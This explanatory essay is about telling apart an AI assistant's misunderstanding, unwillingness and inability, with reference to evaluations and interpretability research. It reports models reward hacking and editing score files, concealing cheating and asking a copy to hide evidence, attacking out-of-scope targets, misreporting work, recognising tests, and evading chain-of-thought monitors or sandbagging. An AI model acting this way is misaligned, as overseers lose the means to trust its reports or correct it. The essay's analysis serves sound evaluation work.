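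Concealment is harder to explain as a misunderstanding, because a system that thinks its method is acceptable has little reason to hide it. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. It also reported that the model concealed misbehaviour, and in incidents OpenAI shared with METR, the model had tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence. Trying to hide evidence suggests that the model expected someone to object, though it could have learned which actions people penalise without learning why. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions in response.

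*OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also acknowledges cheating in its system card for GPT-5.6, the document in which it reports its safety tests. But a high rate of cheating may not come entirely from a model's aims. METR notes that the prompts and the exact wording of the task can also affect it.

A run that ends in cheating also does not show whether the model could have done the task honestly. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400, when it excluded those runs. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

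### Unclear limits and ignored limits

When a system oversteps its instructions, the first thing to check is what it was told. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can break into computer systems within a defined scope. AISI counts it as cheating when a model leaves that scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. In July 2026, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in one of its tests took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

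OpenAI has described the instructions in AISI tests where GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions. The prompt listed the simulated networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. AISI intended the agents to leave everything outside the simulation alone. It had also given them internet access to download tools, but had not told them how they could and could not use it. AISI considers this a possible contributing cause of the actions.

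The agents in this record may have mistakenly taken the list of forbidden systems to be complete, much as the woman's assistant might delete her father's letters because she had only told it to keep tax records. Most people would infer the missing limit, so overlooking it is some evidence that the agents didn't understand what was intended, but only weak evidence that they knew about the limit and didn't comply.

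AISI's later tests of GPT-6 Astra leave less room for this explanation. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model sometimes attacked simulated targets even after AISI had told it that anything not listed as in scope was outside the authorised environment. It sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but went ahead because it considered the action harmless or not explicitly forbidden. Under AISI's clearer wording, the model could no longer reasonably assume that an action was allowed because it was not explicitly forbidden. A system that goes ahead because it considers an action harmless accepts that the limit exists but substitutes its own judgement about it for the principal's.

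GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2 percent of these runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the figures count completed attacks, part of the increase may reflect greater skill. AISI ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and warned that the model may have behaved differently because it detected that the targets were simulated.

OpenAI cited similar problems when it shelved the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a report from the Wall Street Journal, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user for permission.

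CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* describes the alignment tests behind the decision as assessing whether a system follows human intent. Such tests measure compliance, so a poor result does not show whether the model misunderstood. A model that goes ahead without permission may be wrong about what the user allows. A false report is harder to explain as a misunderstanding of intent, because users want to know what their assistant has done. However, a model may also report something false because it has lost track of its own work.

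### The genie that knows but doesn't care

Long before language models existed, writers on AI safety expected that a system could understand what someone wants and still do something else. Rob Bensinger's 2013 essay "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care" imagines someone who asks a superintelligent AI system to fulfil their values and ends up in a heap of ashes. The system was able to both understand and grant the wish, and it did not hate the person, but it acted on a different objective.

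Bensinger was answering people such as Richard Loosemore, who argued that an AI system unable to tell human happiness from a population on a drug drip would be too confused about everything else to be dangerous. Bensinger replied that a system's picture of the world is separate from its objective, so a capable system can learn accurately what people want without its objective changing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Bensinger later worked, also compared this with evolution, noting that people can know why natural selection made sex pleasurable and still use contraceptives. Developers could instruct a system to adopt better values once it understands them, but they would have to build in that instruction at the start, when the system does not yet understand what they mean by it.

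Language models reopened this debate because they could answer ordinary questions about right and wrong. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) accepted that MIRI's researchers had never expected a superintelligent system to misunderstand human values. But he argued that they had expected difficulty both in writing down a function that scores outcomes as people would and in getting a system to pursue it. A system that merely understands people's values doesn't solve the first problem, since it might lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4, however, did about as well as an average person at telling people which outcomes were good, and it usually acted as they intended. Barnett therefore thought MIRI's researchers should consider alignment somewhat easier than they had before, though he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

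Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, replied in the discussion of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He thought the difficulty was getting human values into a system's preferences, and that the complexity of those values mattered because so much would have to go in correctly. Another reply was that a program could also phone a random person and ask what is good, and that nobody thinks this solves any part of the problem. Barnett's defenders answered that a person on the phone is slower than the system and lacks its information, while a language model built into the system could have access to all of that information.

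One commenter asked for evidence that GPT-4 only predicts what people want and doesn't also prefer it. Vojta Kovarik thought that current models do care about people's preferences, and that the real question is whether they would still care under much stronger pressure to achieve a goal.

Both sides of this debate expect a capable system to know what people generally want, so a correct answer about common human values is weak evidence of what the system will do. o3 answered METR's question correctly even though it had reward hacked. General knowledge of this kind also doesn't show whether a system has understood what a particular person intends.

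### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose the woman's mail program shows a target of freeing ten gigabytes, and her assistant reaches it by deleting her father's letters. As with the deleted tax records in the first section, the cause may be misunderstanding, unwillingness or inability. Unwillingness here means only that the assistant follows the target instead of her wishes, not that it feels anything. To find out which it is, she can make her instruction clearer, ask a fresh copy of the assistant what she meant, and remove the target, using a copy of the mailbox each time.

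| Explanation | Clearer instruction | Separate question about what she meant | Incentive removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | The error stops if the new wording covers the missing point | The answer contains the same mistake | The error continues |
| Unwillingness | The error continues or takes another form | The answer is correct, unless the system has a reason to hide what it knows | The error stops or becomes rarer |
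| Inability | The error continues | The answer is correct | The error continues |

Each result is uncertain, so combining them with Bayes's theorem is better than treating any one as decisive. Suppose she initially gives misunderstanding a probability of 0.5 and each of the other two explanations 0.25. The assistant then deletes the letters despite a clearer instruction, answers the separate question correctly, and stops deleting letters when the target disappears. The rates below are invented.

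| Explanation | Before | Error continues | Correct answer | Error stops without target | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Unwillingness | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.86 |
| Inability | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.12 |

The middle columns give the probability of each result under each explanation. The last column is each row's product divided by the sum of the three products, provided the three results are independent given the explanation.

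Removing an incentive can also remove a source of misunderstanding. The assistant may have thought the ten-gigabyte target was part of what the woman wanted, just as a model that can see a scoring program may conclude that the task-setter wants a high score. If the deletions stop when the target is removed, the assistant may have misunderstood her, or it may have been unwilling to do what she wanted. She can test which by leaving the target in place and telling the assistant that keeping personal letters matters more. If it had misunderstood her, it should then stop deleting the letters.

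A clearer instruction such as "do not delete any letters" also suggests that she will check, and an assistant that had understood all along might start to comply for that reason. The assistant may also delete letters because it can't reach the target honestly, in which case inability and unwillingness are both part of the explanation. Giving it a mailbox with plenty of harmless mail to delete would show whether it still deletes letters when it doesn't need to.

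METR's results for o3 fill in part of the first table. The clearer instruction made little difference, and o3 answered the separate question correctly, which together count against misunderstanding. o3 reward hacked much less often on HCAST, where it couldn't see the whole scoring program. That comparison resembles the third test, but the tasks were also different.

### When the system recognises the test

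These comparisons assume that the assistant behaves in a test as it does in ordinary work. If it can recognise a test, it may seem to understand more than it does. Suppose a tester plants the shop message with the refrigerator warranty, and the assistant notices that somebody added it to the mailbox yesterday. The assistant could keep the message because it looks planted, without understanding that the woman needs the warranty.

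This raises the guess rate. In the first section, the warranty test had a guess rate of 0.2, which gave a pass a weight of 4.75. If an assistant recognises the planted message half the time and then always keeps it, the guess rate rises to 0.6. A pass then has a weight of about 1.6, and someone who began undecided ends at a probability of about 0.62 instead of 0.83.

Recognising a test can also make a system seem better intentioned than it is, as with the simulated agent that took the safe path past the lava only when it saw many guardrails. Or it can make a system seem worse intentioned, because a model that thinks its targets are simulated may ignore a limit it would respect if they were real. AISI could not rule this out for GPT-6 Astra, but still counted the actions as failures to follow instructions.

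Developers try to measure how often this happens. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra defines *metagaming* as reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model, rather than only about the task. In *oversight gaming*, the model also acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the intended meaning of the test result. An assistant that wonders whether the warranty is a test and then reads the message carefully is metagaming, but its pass is still informative. The assistant is oversight gaming if it keeps the message only because the message looks like a test.

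OpenAI measures metagaming only where the model writes it down in its reasoning, so a low rate could mean either that the model seldom thinks about tests or that it seldom writes about them. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. METR is somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to catch it, and could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

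### Training on approval

A system can also learn to look as though it has understood without recognising any particular test. Developers often train language models by having people rate or compare replies, then making the preferred kind more likely. If a careful job and a careless one look the same to the rater, they earn the same reward.

Suppose many users rate their mail assistant as soon as it finishes, and some mailboxes contain a message that might matter. One version of the assistant guesses whether to delete it and reports success. It wrongly deletes the message half the time, but users notice only one wrong deletion in five before giving their rating, so it gets a poor rating in 10 percent of these cases. Another version asks first and never wrongly deletes the message, but 15 percent of users dislike the interruption and rate it poorly. With these invented figures, training on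 ratings favours the version that guesses.

Training on raters' approval also favours confident reports over accurate ones, which makes what the assistant says about its own work weaker evidence. Its statements about its motives are weaker evidence too, because raters will probably approve of a model that promises never to cheat. METR found in 2025 that models disavowed cheating when asked and still did it. If training produces this answer whatever the model goes on to do, the answer has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is almost no evidence either way.

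Changing what raters reward can create new problems. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", a model's tendency to give up too easily when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessor but worse at staying within scope. An assistant that learns to keep going may stop asking questions it would once have asked, which would make its silence weaker evidence that it has understood.

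Penalising visible signs of misbehaviour is similarly risky, because a model can avoid the penalty by hiding the signs. METR therefore credits OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning. Developers of the mail assistant could ask some users for a second rating a month later, when they are more likely to have noticed missing letters. They could also keep some checks out of training, so that the assistant cannot learn how to satisfy them.

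## Evidence from inside the model

A developer can record every number an AI system computes while it reads a request, whereas nobody can record everything that goes on in a person's mind. A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and passes each one through dozens of layers of calculation. The numbers it produces at each layer are its *activations*. They are easy to copy, but they don't come with labels explaining what they represent, and researchers can interpret only some of them. If a company runs the assistant on its own computers, the user can't record the activations and depends on what the company measures and reports.

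Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a tester must assume something about how a system plans before inferring its objective from its actions. Recordings of the internal steps that lead to those actions can make such an assumption more or less plausible.

### How a linear probe works

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that looks for one piece of information in a model's activations. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, used probes to find out what a chatbot, LLaMa2Chat-13B, had inferred about its user. They worked in five steps:

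1. *Collect labelled cases.* Language models wrote 13,900 conversations in which the user had a given age group, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status.
2. *Record activations.* The researchers added the words "I think the age of this user is" (or another attribute) to each conversation and recorded the 5,120 numbers that each layer produced at the last token.
3. *Fit a classifier.* They used 80 percent of the conversations to find weights θ that separate, say, adolescents from everyone else. The estimated probability that the user is an adolescent is σ(θ · x), where x is the list of activations and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
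4. *Test it on new cases.* They checked the classifier on the other 20 percent.
5. *Change the representation.* They added a multiple of the weights to the activations while the model was answering a question, which should make it treat the user as an adolescent, and looked at whether the answer changed.

For the last step, they also trained *control probes* on activations from the end of the user's message, without the added sentence. A change succeeded if GPT-4 could tell which answer came from which of two opposite settings, such as high and low socioeconomic status. The table gives the results in percent. The changes were tested on 30 questions per attribute.

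| Attribute | Accuracy on new conversations | Successful changes, original probe | Successful changes, control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98 | 90 | 100 |
| Gender | 94 | 80 | 93 |
| Education | 96 | 87 | 100 |
| Socioeconomic status | 97 | 93 | 97 |

In one case, the chatbot had suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed that no direct flights were available.

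The fifth step is necessary because a probe can find information that the model never uses. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this objection to studies that only read out users' attributes. A change that has no effect is also hard to interpret, because the tester may have pushed the activations in the wrong direction. For truthfulness and sentiment, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that, in every model tested, the best direction for detecting a concept was not the best one for changing it.

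### From written examples to real conversations

Chen and colleagues' accuracies come from conversations that language models wrote to display the attribute being probed. Real users display it less clearly. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on prompts in which users gave explicit cues about themselves. The probes had F1 scores of 0.98 or 0.99 (1 is perfect) on new prompts of the same kind, but between 0.39 and 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored between 0.70 and 0.72 on that kind of conversation.

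For the natural conversations, Holmov and colleagues used the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user as labels, because they wanted to know what the model had inferred, whether or not it was true. These inferences can be wrong even when the user has stated the facts. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2025) found that stereotyped topics shifted models' inferences about the user's identity, and for some groups this happened even after the user had identified with a different group. An assistant that takes the woman for a student because of her hobbies might assume that she has no tax records worth keeping.

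Holmov and colleagues also compressed the model's activations into 128 numbers that encode its beliefs about the user. Changing these numbers in Llama-3.1-8B switched 78 percent of its answers about the chosen attribute, compared with 21 percent for changing the activations directly and 13 percent for a random change. It also switched 37 percent of answers about other attributes, so the method did not fully isolate one belief. When the researchers changed the intent a model attributed to its user, its willingness to answer the same request changed.

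### A probe for what the sender wants

*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) used a probe to look for the intent behind a request, rather than background such as the user's age or education. In the test messages, people share something they have made and want either recognition or criticism. Both kinds of message end in the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now", and differ only in the sentence before them. Kwon used 60 objects and eight wordings of each intent, and tested the probe on wordings not used to train it.

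In all six models tested, the probe identified the intent almost perfectly, while a classifier that only counted words did no better than guessing. When the sender never stated a preference and the model had to infer it from details such as the birdhouse being a birthday present or part of a portfolio, the probe was right 87 to 95 percent of the time and the classifier 65 percent.

Three of the models often failed to act on the intent that the probe could detect. When the sender wanted recognition, these models avoided giving unrequested feedback only 57 to 65 percent of the time. Pushing their activations towards "recognition" raised this to 85 to 98 percent. For Qwen2.5-3B, one of the three, a plain instruction worked nearly as well (93 percent). But telling it to consider what the person was looking for lowered the rate from 65 to 45 percent, apparently because the model treated this as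 encouragement to help.

The probe worked both on models that respected the intent and on models that ignored it, so a successful reading is almost no evidence that a model will comply. It is better evidence that a failure to comply did not come from missing the intent. But a probe that separates two intents doesn't establish that the model understands them. A similar probe might show that the woman's assistant distinguishes freeing space from reducing clutter, even if the assistant is about to delete her father's letters.

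The evidence that these representations affect behaviour is also narrow. In two models, the same push nearly eliminated feedback that senders had asked for. For another pair of intents, wanting support and wanting a solution, random pushes had about as much effect as the learned one. Kwon, who worked alone, wrote the messages for the experiment, so the results may not carry over to real requests.

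### Words a model is disposed to say

A probe finds only what the tester thought to label. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic developed a method that needs no labels, the *Jacobian lens*, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). It translates a layer's activations into a ranked list of words that they make the model more likely to say, now or later. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

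J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the list of activations at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the list at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. J_ℓ measures how a small change at layer ℓ affects the last layer, on average over a thousand texts. Multiplying new activations by J_ℓ and then applying the model's usual final step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary.

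When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to state how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared in the readout even though the model never wrote it. Replacing the "spider" component with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Such replacements worked on 70 percent of 50 similar questions.

The lens can also show how a model assesses a message before it replies. In one example, a user says they took 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and all their pain is gone. While the model is still reading that sentence, the lens's top words include "unsafe" and "dangerous". When the dose is a normal 1,000 milligrams, the top words include "safe". A developer could look for "storage" or "clutter" in the same way while an assistant reads "clear out my old mail".

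This readout has no known guess and slip rates as a test of whether a model has understood a request. It lists single words without the relations between them, so "letters", "father" and "delete" could appear together whether the assistant plans to delete the letters or keep them. A missing word is also weak evidence. When the researchers asked for the next word of a passage, the model correctly gave an adjective, although "adjective" was absent from the readout. "Adjective" did appear when they asked which part of speech would come next.

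Information can also appear in the readout without affecting the task. The researchers gave the model two tasks involving a Spanish passage, and "Spanish" appeared in the readout for both. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

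The lens may be more useful for separating misunderstanding from unwillingness. When Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance but instead edited the file containing the score, the word "manipulation" appeared in the readout as it typed the false numbers. The lens can also help detect that a model has recognised a test. In an invented scenario where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared. When researchers removed the components for those words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised bad behaviour might not show up in the readout.

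People outside Anthropic can try the method on models whose activations they can record. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out a *chain of thought* before they answer or act, and anyone with access to it can read it without special tools. If the woman's assistant writes "she wants a tidier inbox, so archiving is enough", she can correct the assistant before it acts.

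Models sometimes work out part of an answer in their written reasoning. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest components they had found with the lens in Sonnet 4.5, the model got worse at school mathematics problems. The decline was much smaller when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because it could then read intermediate results from its own text. But a model may interpret a short request without writing anything about it.

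A model's written reasoning can also leave out what influenced its answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which the correct option always came first in the examples, and models then favoured the first option. It also describes experiments in which models used hints planted in the prompt but acknowledged them in only a minority of their chains of thought. Suppose a model that relies on a hint mentions it 25 percent of the time, and one that doesn't rely on it never does. A mention would then show that the model relied on the hint, but an omission would be only weak evidence that it didn't, because an omission is still 75 percent as likely from a model that relies on the hint as from one that doesn't.

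A wrong interpretation in an assistant's reasoning is strong evidence of misunderstanding, because the assistant has little reason to write down a misreading it doesn't hold. A correct interpretation is weaker evidence of understanding, for the same reasons that a correct restatement is.

Written reasoning may also become less informative as models change. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that the model's *monitorability*, roughly how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from its reasoning, fell relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these findings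 come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra violated safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text.

Gizmodo notes that OpenAI researchers helped write a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worry about Astra's use of looped Transformers, which run text through the same layers repeatedly. They fear that other companies will take the design further, until people can no longer follow a model's reasoning.

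OpenAI's tests concern misbehaviour, and a model has less reason to hide an honest misreading of a request. But if a model's reasoning tends to omit whatever would count against the model, finding nothing suspicious there is weaker evidence that the model understood the request and intends to comply.

### Where the labels come from

To build a probe that detects understanding itself, a developer needs examples of systems that have understood and systems that haven't. Someone has to label them, usually with the same behavioural tests that the probe was meant to improve on. If half of all systems have understood, about 17 percent of those that pass the warranty test from the first section have not. A probe that perfectly reproduced the test's results would reproduce these mistakes, and a positive reading would be no stronger evidence than a pass. The probe can be more accurate than its labels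 if the mistakes are random, because a simple classifier tends to average them out, but not if they follow a pattern, for instance if every system with the rule "keep anything that sounds official" passes.

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a general version of this problem in 2021 and called it *eliciting latent knowledge*. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond while people watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The system's internals might register the theft, so people train a second program, a *reporter*, to answer questions by reading those internals. They can train it only on cases where they know the right answer. One possible reporter gives the answer that the system's internals contain. Another predicts what a person watching the camera would believe and gives that as its answer. Both are right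 in every training case, and they differ only when the camera image misleads people, which is when people need the reporter most. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered several ways to make training produce the first reporter and found a counterexample to each.

The woman's labels have the same weakness. If they come from occasions when she looked through her mailbox and was satisfied, a probe may learn to detect whether she will be satisfied. It would then give a positive reading for an assistant that had deleted a letter she hadn't yet missed.

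A developer could instead look for signs of doubt, without having to decide whether the system has understood. This helps least when the system is confidently wrong. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* pushed models towards "unknown" on factual questions they had answered wrongly. The models declined to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often when they had been uncertain, but only 2 to 5 points more often when they had been confident.

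A developer can also get labels by controlling what the system is told. They could tell some copies of the assistant that the account is nearly full, withhold this from others, and fit a probe to the difference. These labels are certain, but they record only what each copy has read, and a copy can read that the account is nearly full without concluding that archiving won't help. The probe may also detect the wording. In Kwon's experiment, when each intent had its own vocabulary, a probe at an early layer was perfect on wordings it had seen, but its accuracy fell to 74 percent on unseen ones. The developer should therefore test the probe on copies that learn about the storage problem in some other way, such as from a bounced message, and check whether changing the representation changes their choice between deleting and archiving.

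## How the lack of shared experience limits the judgement

A woman's mother is about to leave hospital with a new hip and will stay with her for a few weeks. The woman tells her assistant, "Make the room comfortable for my mother after her operation." The assistant can set the heating, order things and send her nephew a list of what to move. If the nephew planned the room himself and removed the loose rug so that his grandmother wouldn't trip, the woman would probably trust him to notice the lamp cable too. If the assistant suggests removing the rug, she may trust it in the same way, but she has less reason to.

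People judge understanding from a few signs because they assume that the other party's mistakes occur in the same combinations as their own. Keystone questions depend on the same assumption, which usually holds between people because they have similar bodies and upbringings and share practices such as looking after the sick. The assistant has learned about rugs and hips from text and pictures, so its mistakes may occur in different combinations.

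Suppose, with invented figures, that the nephew, having got the rug right, is 95 percent likely to get each of ten other matters right, and that the assistant, having also got it right, is 70 percent likely. If the ten are otherwise independent, the nephew gets all of them right about 60 percent of the time and the assistant less than 3 percent of the time. A lifetime among people gives the woman a rough idea of the nephew's 95 percent, but she has no such basis for estimating the assistant's 70 percent.

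### The bat, the lion and the octopus

Thomas Nagel's essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) argues that an organism is conscious if there is something it is like to be that organism. Bats find their way by echoes, a sense unlike any of ours. Someone can imagine having webbed arms and hanging upside down, but they learn only what it would be like for a person to live as a bat does. Nagel concluded that some facts about experience may be understood only by creatures similar enough to share the point of view. If he is right, the assistant may never know what the mother's hip feels like, and the woman can't know what it is like to be the assistant, if it is like anything.

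Daniel Dennett replied in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) that studying a bat's nervous system and behaviour can reveal what it notices, what it ignores and what matters to it. He doubted that this would miss anything important. A principal doesn't need to settle this dispute, because she needs right answers about the room, and the assistant could give them without feeling any pain. But she does need to know whether a system without the experience can find those answers in practice.

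Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." Just before this, he described travellers who have mastered a country's language and still can't make sense of its people. The usual reading is that words get their meaning from the activities they are used in, and a lion's activities are too unlike ours for us to understand its words.

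An obvious reply is that we would understand some of what lions said, because they too get hungry and protect their young. Donald Davidson objected more generally that if we could make nothing of a creature's sounds, we would have no grounds for calling them speech. Unlike the lion, a language model learned from human conversation and is easy to understand, but it doesn't take part in most of the activities that people talk about. The woman would notice at once if she couldn't follow a lion, but she can't tell from the assistant's fluent replies that it lacks this shared experience.

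In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar concern to language models. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place. The octopus handles small talk well, and when the islander reports building a catapult for coconuts, it can reply with something like "great job". Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

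Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate by them, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on expressions cannot learn this relation. The islander may still find the octopus's earlier replies meaningful, because people readily read intention into words.

The main reply is that text contains more information about the world than the story assumes. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in *Meaning Without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022) that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, which a system can learn from text. Current models give sensible advice about bears, partly because people have written so much of it, while the islanders had sent each other none. Many current models also learn from images, and Bender and Koller restricted their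 claim to systems trained on text alone. The story is still a useful warning about the mother's room, because an assistant can talk pleasantly about recovery for a long time before someone asks a question that nobody has written about.

### How closely models match people's ratings

Psychologists measure how much experience contributes to a concept by asking people, for instance, how much they experience "flower" by smelling. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) put such questions to four language models and compared the answers with existing ratings from more than 4,000 people, across about 4,442 words and 18 dimensions. Seven dimensions, such as how pleasant a word is, were not directly about the body. Six concerned the senses, including sensations from inside the body, and five concerned actions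 with parts of the body, such as the legs.

The researchers checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. They found no evidence of a shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons on the seven general dimensions, but in only 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for actions. Those six sensory and action comparisons all involved GPT-4.

*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gives some of the correlations for GPT-4. They exceeded 0.90 for pleasantness but reached only 0.58 for actions with the foot or leg. This may be because people seldom describe movements in writing. Getting out of bed with a stiff hip is largely a matter of movement, the area where these models matched people least.

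Other judgements about the senses are easier to learn from text. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) described pairs of stimuli to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and asked how similar the two were. They described colours by the codes that web pages use, and included three real human ratings in each prompt as examples. The models' ratings correlated with people's at up to 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness and colour, 0.57 for spoken consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for the sound of different instruments.

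GPT-4's low figure for consonants is about as high as the data allowed, since two halves of the human group correlated with each other at only 0.46. Pitch, loudness and colour may be easier because numbers can specify them, while nobody has a comparable code for the ache in a healing hip. The study also used averages over many people, which are a weak guide to how one particular person will feel.

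It is unclear how much images help. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved most over the text-only GPT-3.5 on dimensions that people associate with sight. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways too, and Marjieh and colleagues found that it improved no more on colours than on pitch or taste.

*Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made a cleaner comparison by pairing models trained on images with the text models they were built from. It used 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people can answer by imagining the situation, such as whether your elbows are higher or lower than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. Across four pairs, training on images raised accuracy by an average of only 2.3 percentage points. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 69 percent right, while people got 86 percent.

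Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A failure of Imagination*, looked for the reason by asking models to count the rectangles and trapeziums in a drawing, given either the picture or the coordinates of its lines. Qwen 2.5 VL and Pixtral did far better with the picture. With the coordinates, they did no better than their text-only counterparts, so learning to use pictures had not taught them to visualise what they read. A model improved substantially when it was trained to produce, from the text, the internal activations it would have had with the picture. These are fairly small models, and larger ones may behave differently. Still, it would make sense for the woman to send the assistant a photograph of the room as well as a description.

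Newer models answer more like people when asked directly about experience. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models rated 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, such as touch and emotion. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, and the estimated limit, set by disagreement among people, was 0.89. Larger models did better.

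The result was very different when the models could say whatever came to mind. Each model listed four properties or situations for each of 293 abstract nouns, and the researchers sorted the answers into categories such as emotion, social life and word association. No model's pattern correlated with people's above 0.37, against an estimated human limit of 0.97. The models gave more word associations than people did and mentioned emotions and inner states less. They resembled each other more than they resembled people, and larger models were not reliably closer to people.

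Free association differs greatly from planning a room, and a model can associate words differently from people and still understand them. But if the pattern carries over, the assistant might order the pillows and blankets associated with "comfortable" and overlook the mother's fear of falling, although it would describe that fear well if asked. The woman can reduce this risk by asking the assistant directly what her mother will find painful or frightening.

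Averages can also hide a lack of variation. In *FoodSense* (2026), models looked at photographs of food and predicted how people would rate its taste, smell, texture and sound. InternVL2.5-26B's taste ratings averaged 4.49, compared with 3.88 for people's. More seriously, the model gave almost every dish the same taste rating, with a standard deviation of only 0.08, compared with 0.50 for people's ratings. An assistant could likewise have a reasonable idea of what patients find comfortable on average but hardly adjust it for each patient.

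### What people born blind know about colour

People born blind have learned about colour without seeing it, so their knowledge gives an idea of how much description can teach. According to *Consensus Paper*, a 2023 review of research on abstract concepts, many of them know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle.

Judy Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, distinguished knowing facts about colour from understanding how colour works. Blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow. But both groups inferred that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to share a colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. They also made similar inferences about objects the researchers invented. Under the working definition in this reference, those inferences matter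 more than knowing that bananas are yellow, because they give the right answer in situations nobody had described.

Lacking an experience does leave gaps in judgement, though. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than bears, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows. In another experiment, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them. Similarly, the models recognised emotions when asked but seldom brought them up. Ignoring colour is sensible for someone who can't see it, but the assistant has to take pain into account when it plans, even though pain plays no part in its own activity.

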